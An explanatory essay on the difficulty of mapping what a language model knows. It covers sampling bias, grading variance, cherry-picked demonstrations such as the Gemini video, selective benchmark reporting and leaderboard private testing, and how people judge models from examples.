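# Why it is hard to map what a language model knows: coverage, sampling bias and the grading of open-ended answers

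## What a map of a model's knowledge would have to contain

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its predictions improve. The model learns facts in the process. For example, it can learn from this text that Paris is the capital of France, without anyone entering the fact by hand, and then state it, answer questions about it and correct someone who says Lyon. People now ask such models about medicine, law, history and films, so it would be useful to know which questions they answer well. A knowledge map would show this region by region, across the whole range of questions someone might ask.

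Mapping what a database contains is manageable because one can use its index to list the entries, count them and check a few hundred. A language model has no such index. Its facts are stored in its parameters, mixed with grammar, style and everything else it learned, and a given fact may not even have a single location. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for such locations. They took simple facts, such as a country's official language, asked for each in several formats (an open question, a blank to fill, multiple choice, a statement to verify), and searched for small groups of components that mattered for only one fact in one format. In one 7-billion-parameter model, switching off such a group lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format, but lowered accuracy on the same fact in other formats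 by no more than 8 percent. The search rewarded separation between formats, so it does not show that they share nothing, and Elhelo and colleagues did find some overlap, especially among multiple-choice tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stores each fact as a single entry used for every format.

Inspecting a model's internals has not produced an inventory of its knowledge either. Anthropic extracted millions of "features" from the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet and described the result as a "rough conceptual map". Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a recognisable topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model could list all the London boroughs on request, but the extracted features covered only about 60 percent of them. Even a feature for a borough would not show which facts about that borough the model gets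 right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether internal methods reliably show that a model has stored a particular fact. For now, finding out what a model knows requires asking it questions.

### The map as a formula

Asking is the only general method, so it makes sense to define knowledge by it. Knowledge, as measured, is a model's tendency to answer questions about a fact correctly, given a stated way of asking and grading. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, think "belief" is an equally appropriate word, because the statements they collected from a model included false and contradictory ones. The definition above leaves open whether a model believes or understands anything.

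For a region R of possible questions, the map then has the value

M(R) = Σ w(q) · P(answer graded correct | q, e, g)

where the sum runs over every question q in R and the weights w(q) add up to 1. In words, M(R) is a weighted average of the model's chances of answering each question correctly. The formula is short, but someone has to decide what goes into each symbol.

The region R might be "questions about chemical elements" or "questions in Portuguese about Brazilian law". Whoever draws the map has to decide where its border lies, for example whether the chemistry region includes questions that rest on a false premise or need a calculation.

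The weights w(q) set how much each question counts, and different weights can give very different but equally correct values of M(R) for the same model. Suppose a region holds 100 questions about famous people and 900 about obscure ones, and a model answers 95 percent of the famous-people questions correctly and 20 percent of the rest. If every question counts the same, M(R) is 27.5 percent. If the weights follow what users ask, and 90 percent of their queries are about famous people, M(R) is 87.5 percent.

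P is a probability because a model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Calderon and colleagues put each question to each model eight times and divided the number of correct replies by the number of correct and incorrect replies together. They left out refusals and replies that the grader could not settle. This had little effect in their data, where such replies made up less than 5 percent, but it can matter a lot for a model that often abstains. If a model gives two right answers, one wrong answer and five replies of "I don't know", it scores 67 percent under this rule and 25 percent if abstentions count as failures.

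Here e stands for elicitation, which covers everything a tester does to get an answer out of the model, including the wording, any worked examples, the setting that controls randomness, and whether the model can reason before it answers. The grader is g. Most graders compare the model's response with a reference answer, which the tester treats as correct. A program can check for an exact match, which takes little compute but fails on trivial differences, such as "November 1867" when the reference answer is "1867". Alternatively, a person can read the response, or the tester can use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

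### How many questions there are

A map covering one million entities (people, places, films, species), with 20 properties of each, 10 phrasings of each question and 20 languages, would need 4 billion questions. Those figures are invented and modest, and the real ones are higher. *Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of Wikidata, a database of facts maintained by volunteers, as 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements. Asking about each statement in 10 phrasings and 20 languages would take 324 billion questions, each about a single isolated fact. Asking which of two people was born first, for every pair among a million people, would add about 500 billion more. These counts leave out questions that need an explanation.

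One could keep adding questions, and there is no natural list of all of them. Nothing about the model determines whether two phrasings count as one question or two, whether a village's population in 1911 belongs on the list with the boiling point of water, or whether Welsh counts as much as English. The share of everything that a model knows is therefore undefined until someone chooses a target population (all the questions about which a conclusion is to be drawn) and a set of weights.

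Size, by contrast, is a problem statisticians solved long ago. If a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a list, giving each an equal chance of selection, and the model answers 70 percent correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000)). The margin is practically the same whether the list holds four million questions or four billion, a fact pollsters also rely on.

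A random sample has to be drawn from a list or other source of questions, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The frame rarely matches the target population exactly. One built from Wikidata, for example, leaves out whatever its volunteers never recorded. Such gaps can cause bias, which is error in one direction that comes from how the sample was drawn. A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from chance in which questions are drawn, but it doesn't reduce bias. With 100,000 questions from the same frame, the margin of error becomes ten times narrower but is still centered on the same wrong number. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, similarly notes that a benchmark, a fixed question set developers use to compare models, can give the same score every time while systematically under-covering its subject.

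Few benchmarks draw their items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, covering all kinds of ability and not just factual knowledge. It points out that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. About 17 percent of the benchmarks used random sampling at some point in their construction, including 7 percent that used no other method. Another 12.3 percent took all their items from readily available datasets.

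The meaning of a score from such a set depends on the claim it is used to support. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the broader universe. This distinction is a useful correction to common practice, but it isn't enough to produce a map, because the population is still defined by its similarity to the benchmark.

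### Where the errors come in

A map of a model's knowledge can be wrong because of which questions were asked, how the answers were elicited, or how they were graded. Each problem needs its own fix, since adding questions does not correct a bad prompt, and improving the prompt does not stop a judge from marking correct answers wrong.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts this into a formula for the variance of a score, meaning how much the score would scatter if one repeated the whole exercise with other questions, wordings and judges. Without the terms for interactions and leftover noise, it reads

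Var(score) ≈ σ²(questions)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(judges)/J

for N questions, V wordings and J judges. Each σ² measures how far results differ from one question, wording or judge to the next. Most testers use one wording and one judge, so V and J equal 1. They can then raise N as far as their budget allows, and the last two terms stay exactly where they were. The usual error bar takes in only the first term, so it keeps shrinking and becomes less and less honest.

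The largest source of variance differs between benchmarks. On a safety benchmark where three judge models assessed 141 responses, Messing found that differences between judges made up 43.8 percent of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular items another 16.7 percent. The wording of the prompt hardly mattered. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects that is graded with an answer key instead of a judge, the questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompt wordings. Judges probably add less variance to factual tests than to the safety benchmark, since a birth year leaves less room for dispute than the adequacy of a refusal. Free-form answers on contested subjects may well be closer to the safety case.

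Messing acknowledges that any such calculation is limited, because variance measures only disagreement. If all three judges share a misconception, or all the questions come from the same narrow part of a subject, the results will agree closely and still be wrong. Detecting such errors requires evidence from outside the test.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked in a particular way, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing. For this reason, Hu and colleagues treat prompt-dependent results as lower bounds on what a model knows. That holds as long as lucky guesses are rare. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows none of the answers would score 25 percent on average by guessing, so its score would overstate what it knows.

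### Why exams work for people

Schools face a version of the same problem and handle it fairly well. A geography teacher asks for twenty capitals and draws a conclusion about nearly two hundred. This works because a syllabus defines the full set of possible questions, and because pupils learn capitals in a familiar order, so a child who can name the capital of Mongolia can almost certainly name the capital of France.

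*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) works out what this inference assumes for concepts such as the haiku or the Nash equilibrium. People misunderstand a concept in a few structured ways, though countless others are possible in theory. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a small "keystone" set of questions that only people who understand the concept will answer entirely correctly. The same set is a valid test for a model if models misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do.

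They then tested whether that holds, using seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that required producing an example and 40 percent of those that required editing one. People who can define a haiku correctly don't usually fail to write one that often. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the percentages may be out of date, and the study covers concepts, which have rules, rather than facts like birth dates, which don't. Even so, a syllabus made for people can be reused for models, but the assumption about how errors cluster has to be checked again.

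The limited evidence on question difficulty supports the same conclusion. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was for 22 models, and found only a weak relationship with the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers. NIST allows that people and models may find different things hard, or that the labels may have been poor to begin with. Either way, a tester who sees a model answer a question marked "expert" cannot assume that it would answer the ones marked "undergraduate". Mancoridis and colleagues accept that performance on a random sample of exam questions predicts performance on further questions from the same source. But the exam result does not support the broader conclusions about a model that it would support about a human candidate.

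### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model how much it knows does not produce a usable estimate. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual persons it knew, the reply began with a denial that it knew any, then gave a figure of "millions to billions", with qualifications. That range spans a factor of a thousand, which is too wide to be useful. A large-scale extraction of facts from GPT-4.1, a model from the same developer, gave a specific count of 1,200,692 entries for people, although these include duplicates and invented persons. The model's failure to estimate the number is unsurprising because it generates the reply as it generates any other text, without going through its stored facts and counting them.

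Some evidence points the other way. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models on the diaries of up to 64,000 invented people, each with between one and eight entries, and then asked them for all of a given person's entries. An answer counted only if it had the right number of entries and every entry was correct. The smaller models tended to stop after a seemingly random number of entries. Models with enough parameters and enough training data stopped at the right number, although the question didn't indicate how many entries to expect.

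So a model can learn how much it knows about one subject, under favourable conditions. Prato and colleagues had included 90 percent of the questions, with their answers, in the training data, which gave the models ample practice at this exact task. But to train a model to report a total across all subjects, a developer would first need the correct totals, and those would have to come from the map.

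## Selected demonstrations and what they do to perceived ability

Most people form their first opinion of a language model from a demonstration, such as a screenshot of a clever answer, a launch video, or a ridiculous mistake that someone shared. Demonstrations resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient's strange reaction to a drug. A case report shows that the reaction can happen but not how often, because doctors write up the remarkable patients and leave out the thousands who took the drug without incident.

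In terms of the formula for M(R), a demonstration is one graded answer to one question asked in one way, and somebody chose it. Cherry-picking means showing selected outputs, good or bad, without saying how many there were in total or how they were selected. It doesn't require dishonesty, and most of it probably involves none.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that all of N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, so

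P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model answers a question correctly 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 63 percent in 100 tries and 95 percent in 300. Someone who generates 300 answers in an afternoon and posts the best one can make a model that is nearly always wrong look right. For a small success rate p, about 3/p tries give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, so a rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 tries.

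Critics can use the same formula. A model that is right 95 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of giving at least one wrong answer in 100 tries. A patient critic can therefore get a genuine screenshot of an embarrassing error from a very good model.

Selection also removes most of the information a success would give about a model's ability. Suppose one model gets a question right 90 percent of the time and another gets it right 5 percent of the time. If each gets a single try, announced in advance, a correct answer is 18 times as likely from the better model. If each gets 100 tries and only the best is shown, the better model is practically certain to produce a correct answer, but the worse one has a 99.4 percent chance of doing so too, so seeing a correct answer barely helps a viewer tell which model it came from.

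The formula assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. This is reasonable when the model answers the same question repeatedly with randomness on. The assumption fails when randomness is off, because every try gives the same output. It can also mislead when the tries cover different questions, some easy for the model and some impossible.

### The argument over GPT-3

In 2020 many hobbyists tried OpenAI's GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. A post that year on the forum LessWrong, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, warned that these players could easily fool themselves. They could trim off a weak ending, or undo a reply and, because replies were random, retry until they got a good one. They were then more likely to share interesting transcripts than boring failures, and other people upvoted, linked to and reshared the most interesting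 of those.

The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of a model's replies are good and a player generates up to five replies, stopping at the first good one. The player gets a good reply 41 percent of the time. If players share half of the good results and 5 percent of the bad ones, 87 percent of shared transcripts are good. If readers then pass on good transcripts ten times as often as bad ones, nearly 99 percent of reshared transcripts are good. Without anyone lying, a model that gives a good reply one time in ten looks almost infallible to people who see only the reshared transcripts.

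The writer Gwern, who had run many GPT-3 experiments, replied that bad prompting and sampling were a bigger problem. In Gwern's account, cherry-picking can raise the ratio of good samples from 1:100 to 1:1, but a bad prompt or bad settings can lower it from 1:1 to one in billions. If a tester turns randomness off and the model's most probable answer is wrong, the model will give that wrong answer every time. But if the tester turned randomness on, generated several replies and had software rank them, the software might almost always rank the right answer first. Gwern said that this had happened in some of the failures then being shared, and that critics liked sharing bad samples even more than enthusiasts liked sharing good ones.

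The ratios are rhetorical, since the reply gives no counts to support them, but the mechanism is real. It differs from cherry-picking, where someone who posts the best of 300 replies misreports how often the model succeeds. Someone with a bad prompt may report the success rate for that prompt accurately and be wrong only in concluding that the model can't answer the question at all. If ordinary users would type the same bad prompt, the low rate is the one they should care about.

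A tester who generates several replies and keeps the top-ranked one is testing a different system from a tester who takes the first reply. Either method is legitimate if the tester applies it the same way to every question. The result is misleading, however, when a person does the ranking, recognises the right answer because they already know it, and credits the model with the choice.

The thread also contains a complaint that enthusiasts worked hard to get GPT-3 to add numbers with several digits, and took its success on small sums as a sign that it had learned arithmetic. The model might instead have memorized those answers. One commenter thought that the wrong answers to larger sums would help distinguish between these explanations, but that few people had examined them closely. Discarding failures therefore loses information about why a model succeeds, as well as how often.

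A small experiment by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) shows how a sceptic can avoid the charge of cherry-picking. A LessWrong user had claimed that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He rewrote the prompt to allow "I don't know" as well, added three worked examples, and asked 25 questions. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to a few meaningful questions, such as whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" to many easy ones. When it gave an actual answer, it was right five times and wrong twice.

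Davis published every example he had run with that prompt. He also disclosed that he had tried some of the questions with the original prompt, and he summarized those results in a sentence without including the transcripts. Readers therefore know how many tries he made and what he left out. But he wrote the questions himself with a particular weakness in mind, so five out of seven does not estimate GPT-3's accuracy on any broader set of questions. Davis called the sample very small.

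### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

Developers also choose which examples to show, and some disclose more than others about how they chose. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019 with text samples. In a footnote to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it acknowledged that staff had chosen the samples by hand and were engaging in "some meta-cherry-picking", but said they believed the samples were not too unrepresentative.

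The post also says that getting a good sample took "a few tries". GPT-2 seemed to produce reasonable text about half the time on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do poorly on technical or esoteric subjects. At a 50 percent success rate, the best of three tries is reasonable 87.5 percent of the time. If the rate on an esoteric subject were 5 percent, an invented figure, the best of three would be reasonable 14 percent of the time. Showing only the best of three would therefore add 37.5 percentage points to the apparent success rate on Brexit but only 9 points on the esoteric subject, which would widen the apparent gap between them.

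The 50 percent figure is only an impression, and the post does not define "reasonable". But in May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting, which let outsiders count for themselves.

Google's December 2023 presentation of its Gemini model had a different problem, mainly with elicitation. A video appeared to show Gemini watching a Google employee perform simple activities and commenting aloud as they happened. According to The Decoder's *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach to demonstrating Gemini's multimodal capabilities* (2023), the exchange involved no voice interaction and did not happen in real time. Google had given the model still images from the footage and written prompts.

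In one scene, Gemini seems to recognise from the employee's moving hand that he is playing rock, paper, scissors. *How it's Made*, a Google blog post (Chen, 2023), shows how this worked. Given each photograph separately, Gemini described an open hand, mistook a fist for a person knocking on a wooden door, and read two extended fingers as the number two. It named the game after Chen put all three photographs into one prompt and added "Hint: it's a game."

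Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison, 2023). Business Insider quoted a similar defence, that all the prompts and outputs were genuine. The outputs may well be genuine, but that doesn't answer the main complaint. Identifying a game from three well-chosen photographs and a hint is much easier than identifying it from live video, and SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that people who watched only the footage couldn't necessarily tell how much help the model had received. The video's YouTube description linked to the blog post and carried a disclaimer about reduced delays and shortened outputs. Business Insider found that disclaimer nowhere else, although a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had drawn more than 7 million views.

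### Counting every attempt

Claims that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics usually leave out the other attempts, as the shared GPT-3 transcripts did. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." They call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know which other problems the systems attempted.

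To remedy this, they fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom maintains a catalogue of the questions posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. From it he picked 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 that he considered difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof, so no human or LLM judge has to assess the argument. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. This tests the ability to find proofs, which is very different from recalling facts, but it is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a controlled result with a looser one for the same model and problems.

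*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested five models on 68 problems. Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved 2, or 3 percent. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved 5 problems, or 7 percent. The total cost was more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, or $10,000 per solved problem. A company could have truthfully announced the five solutions without mentioning the unsolved problems, the extra attempts or the cost. Epoch AI says that the 7 percent figure is not a benchmark score.

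The record of individual attempts is more informative than either percentage:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other problems, two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 |

A single value of p would summarize these results poorly. The model succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7 percent, but it seems to solve two of the problems almost every time and most of the others rarely or never. A few failures also don't prove that the model can't solve a problem. If it could solve a problem 63 percent of the time, it would still fail three times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

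Even the strict score depended on a decision made after the run. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but its prices were not yet public, so the testers had calculated its spending using another model's lower prices. At the real prices this solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. Including it would have raised the score from 3 to 4 percent. They acknowledge that their correction is imperfect, because the model was shown a misleading figure for its remaining budget and might otherwise have paced its work differently.

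By 29 October 2026 the number of solved problems had risen to 17. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists solutions by anyone, with or without AI, including many from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. The counts of 2, 5 and 17 are all correct and come from the same list of 68 problems, but only the count of 2 gives a success rate for a stated model, budget and number of tries.

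### Choosing among scores

A benchmark score summarises many answers, so it is harder to distort by picking a lucky answer. But a developer with several scores can still choose which to publish. In July 2024, Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* described how OpenAI had compared GPT-4o with competitors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The comparison used GPT-4o's score of 88.7 percent, which it achieved by working through the questions step by step. The other models had not done so, and under their conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent. OpenAI's caption mentioned the step-by-step method but did not make clear that the other models had not used it.

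The same announcement covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for a rival model a few months earlier. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four but has no evidence of it. The suspicion is understandable. If two models are equally good and each of ten benchmarks is like a coin toss between them, a given model has a 38 percent chance of leading on at least six. Its developer could then publish only six benchmarks and show the model leading on all of them.

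Developers can also choose among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operators let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the same period.

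The effect comes from noise in the scores. Each version's measured score is its true score plus an error that depends on which prompts and voters it happened to get. The version with the highest measured score tends to have a positive error, so on average its measured score overstates its true score. If all the versions are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winner's score will be too high by an average of about 0.56σ with two versions, 1.5σ with ten and 2σ with 27.

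Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of about 20 points either way. If these are 95 percent margins, the standard deviation of each score is about 11 points, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Publishing the better of two identical entries would then add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 22. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

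Some of that second gap may be real. Any sensible developer tries several versions and releases the best, and this benefits users if the chosen version is better. The bias is only the part of the winner's lead that came from luck, and a fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove most of it. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They propose that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

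How much Meta gained is unknown, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of its private versions. Their simulation doesn't settle the question either, since the paper puts the benefit at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Most of the team works at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, an interest they disclose. Neither the argument about luck nor the experiment with identical entries depends on any of this.

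### How people judge a model from what they have seen

An inflated reputation would do little harm if people revised their opinion as soon as they used the model themselves. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They recruited 162 people in the United States and used a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Participants saw a page that introduced a model and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then worked with a model from the same family. For 54 of them the page described a stronger model than the one they used, for 54 a weaker one, and for 54 the same one. Everyone used their model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a job, and invent humorous acronyms.

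Before they began, participants given the flattering description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those given the unflattering description rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the two groups' ratings were closer but still differed. Each step up in the model's actual strength raised the quality of the participants' work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description had no statistically detectable effect on it.

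Morabito and colleagues then looked at how much each person's opinion had changed and what predicted the change. They report standardised coefficients (β), which give the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the predictor.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
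| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the person's confidence in working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality differs reliably from zero. People who felt that the model exceeded their expectations had a higher opinion of it afterwards, and the quality of what they produced with it made little difference.

This result is only suggestive. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades had a correlation of just 0.30 with those of human raters, about the same as between the raters themselves. A noisy measure of quality will correlate weakly with everything, although this one did pick up the differences between strong and weak models. In addition, the same person answered two closely related questions in one session: whether the model met expectations and whether they thought better of it. One sentence in the paper's description of the procedure also places the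 first questionnaire before the page about the model. If that is correct, the page could not have caused the initial gap. The rest of the paper is written as if the page came first, which also fits the results better.

The participants saw a description and some scores, so the result applies only indirectly to striking examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) came closer in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another question, and asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

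For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, software could partly predict the changes. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the judgements and applied it to 10,000 new pairs. The average predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. People apparently reason that a model which fails an easy question will also fail a hard one, but they infer little from success on the easy question. A critic who shares a screenshot of a failure is therefore likely to change more minds than an enthusiast who shares a success. People judge each other in roughly the same way, but this reasoning can mislead them about models, whose errors don't follow the human pattern. For example, after Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident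 that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it answered that question incorrectly.

Such misjudgements affect which questions people give to a model, and therefore how well it does in use. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users correctly see the first model's limits, they will ask it only arithmetic questions and always get right answers. If they conclude that the second is good at all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, so the more knowledgeable model will do worse. The weights w(q) in the formula for M(R) therefore depend partly on the model's reputation.

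To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs about eight of them matched the answers. For a single question the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated belief that it will, and α sets how much it matters to be doubtful when the model is wrong. With α = 1, the score suits someone who would use a model whenever they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right. With α = 99, it suits someone who would insist on 99 percent. They averaged the score over many pairs of questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

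GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99 percent threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. The best model at the 99 percent threshold scored 0.392, a small lead to establish from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs in the calculation came from the software that imitates people's judgements. All eight models are also old now, and people may since have learned to generalise differently.

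### What a demonstration can support

A demonstration can show that an output is possible, which is sometimes enough. A proof of an open conjecture is equally valid whether it took one attempt or two hundred, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the contributions AI systems have already made to research mathematics as "an existence proof". Similarly, a single invented citation refutes the claim that a model never invents them. Short answers need more care, because a correct yes or no may be a lucky guess.

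To support a claim about how often a model succeeds, whoever presents the demonstration must disclose at least the number of tries, the rule for selecting what to show, the exact prompt, the settings and all the outputs. Readers need the number of tries to calculate a success rate and its margin of error. For example, 18 correct answers in 20 tries gives a rate of 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 68 to 99 percent. The selection rule shows whether a reply was the first or the best of twenty. Presenters should fix this rule before they see the replies, since otherwise they can always find one that favours the replies they like. The prompt would have revealed the hint in the rock, paper, scissors scene. The settings include the version of the model, the degree of randomness, any ranking of replies, and the tools and budget available. Epoch AI states that its tests on open problems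 give each model four runs per problem, a limit of one million tokens (words or word fragments) of output per run, and access to Python, a command line and web search.

Publishing all the outputs lets readers apply their own standard of a good answer, and may correct their impression in a way that a percentage does not. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that reading "only 30% of completions produced correct answers" is not the same as seeing the stupid answers that make up the other 70 percent. This person had begun to record every retry, to sample repeatedly wherever a reply seemed impressive, and to include some failures, but doubted that anyone would want to read all the bad runs. Someone else suggested a button that would share a transcript with its settings and the replies the user had rejected. Readers could then count the rejected replies without having to read them.

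Disclosing all of this turns a demonstration into a small experiment that others can check and repeat, though it still measures success only on the questions its maker thought to ask.

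## Fixed question sets and the questions nobody wrote

A benchmark avoids most of the problems with demonstrations. Its makers choose the questions in advance, every model answers all of them, and anyone can see how many each model got wrong. But the makers exclude some kinds of question at every step, as they decide which subjects to cover, find a source of questions (the sampling frame), write or draw questions from it, discard the unsuitable ones and record a reference answer for each one left.

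SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required each question to have a single indisputable answer, which rules out contested matters and most explanations. The answer also had to stay the same over time. The person who wrote the question had to link to a web page supporting the answer, and a second person had to arrive at the same answer independently. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. These rules are sensible and make grading easier, but together they limit the test to short, stable, undisputed facts that two people can find online, mostly on Wikipedia.

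### A narrow margin around the wrong number

Suppose the target population contains few well-known facts and many obscure ones, and the test's makers think of the well-known ones more easily.

| Kind of fact | Share of population | Share of test | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Obscure | 60% | 10% | 20% |

The model's accuracy on the population is 0.1 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 percent. On the test it is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 71 percent. With 1,000 questions, the usual 95 percent interval is about 3 points either way, so the makers would report a range of 68 to 74 percent, far above the model's accuracy on the population.

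Reweighting fixes this if the makers know which group each question belongs to and how large each group is in the population. They multiply the accuracy in each group by its population share instead of its test share, and get 36 percent. The margin of error widens to about 5 points, because the 100 questions about obscure facts now carry 60 percent of the weight. If they had divided the 1,000 questions in the population's proportions from the start, the margin would have been about 2.6 points. Statisticians call dividing the questions this way stratification, and the groups strata.

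Reweighting assumes that the questions in each group are a fair sample of that group. If all 100 obscure questions were about the founding dates of Colombian towns, those dates would account for 60 percent of the reweighted result.

It also can't help with a group that has no questions at all. If the test left out obscure facts, which make up 60 percent of the population, the other two groups would contribute 24 percentage points to the model's overall accuracy, and the obscure facts could add anything from 0 to 60. The model's accuracy could then be anywhere between 24 and 84 percent. Narrowing that range would require new questions or an assumption about the missing ones.

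### Drawing facts from a database

Drawing questions from a database makes a test less dependent on what its makers think of. LAMA, an influential test from 2019, turned database facts into sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of France is ___." Its Wikidata portion has about 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations (such as "has capital" or "native language"), but it covers only subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

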